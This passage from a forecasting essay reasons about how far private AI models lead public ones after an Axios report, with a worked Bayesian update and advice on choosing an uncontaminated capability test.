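A single good outside test should move the estimate much further than the Axios report did. Suppose an evaluator finds that the best private model's time horizon is only 1.3 times as long as the best public model's. Suppose also that the chance of this finding is 70% if the lag is under three months, 15% if it is three to nine months, and 3% if it is longer. The probabilities of those three lags after the Axios report, 41%, 41% and 18%, would then become 81%, 17% and 2%.

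A forecaster can also wait to see when any company gives the public a model as good as the ones that alarmed employees in November 2026. If one is available by late February 2027, the lag was about three months plus however old the alarming models were when Axios reported on them. That lag would exceed nine months only if those models had existed since before late May 2026. If the public still has nothing comparable in late August 2027, the lag is over nine months, and the forecaster should become more confident that the gap is large.

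The forecaster needs to choose in advance a test of whether a later model is "as good" as the private one. Proving the Riemann hypothesis again would be a poor test because the proof is now public and later models may have learned it. New problems of similar difficulty would be better. Later models should get the same help and budget that the private model had, if the company discloses what those were.

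Slower private progress would also shrink the gap for any given lag. If the loss of OpenAI's next base models falls at roughly its old rate, as gw's explanation implies, a forecaster should use a longer doubling time for future progress.
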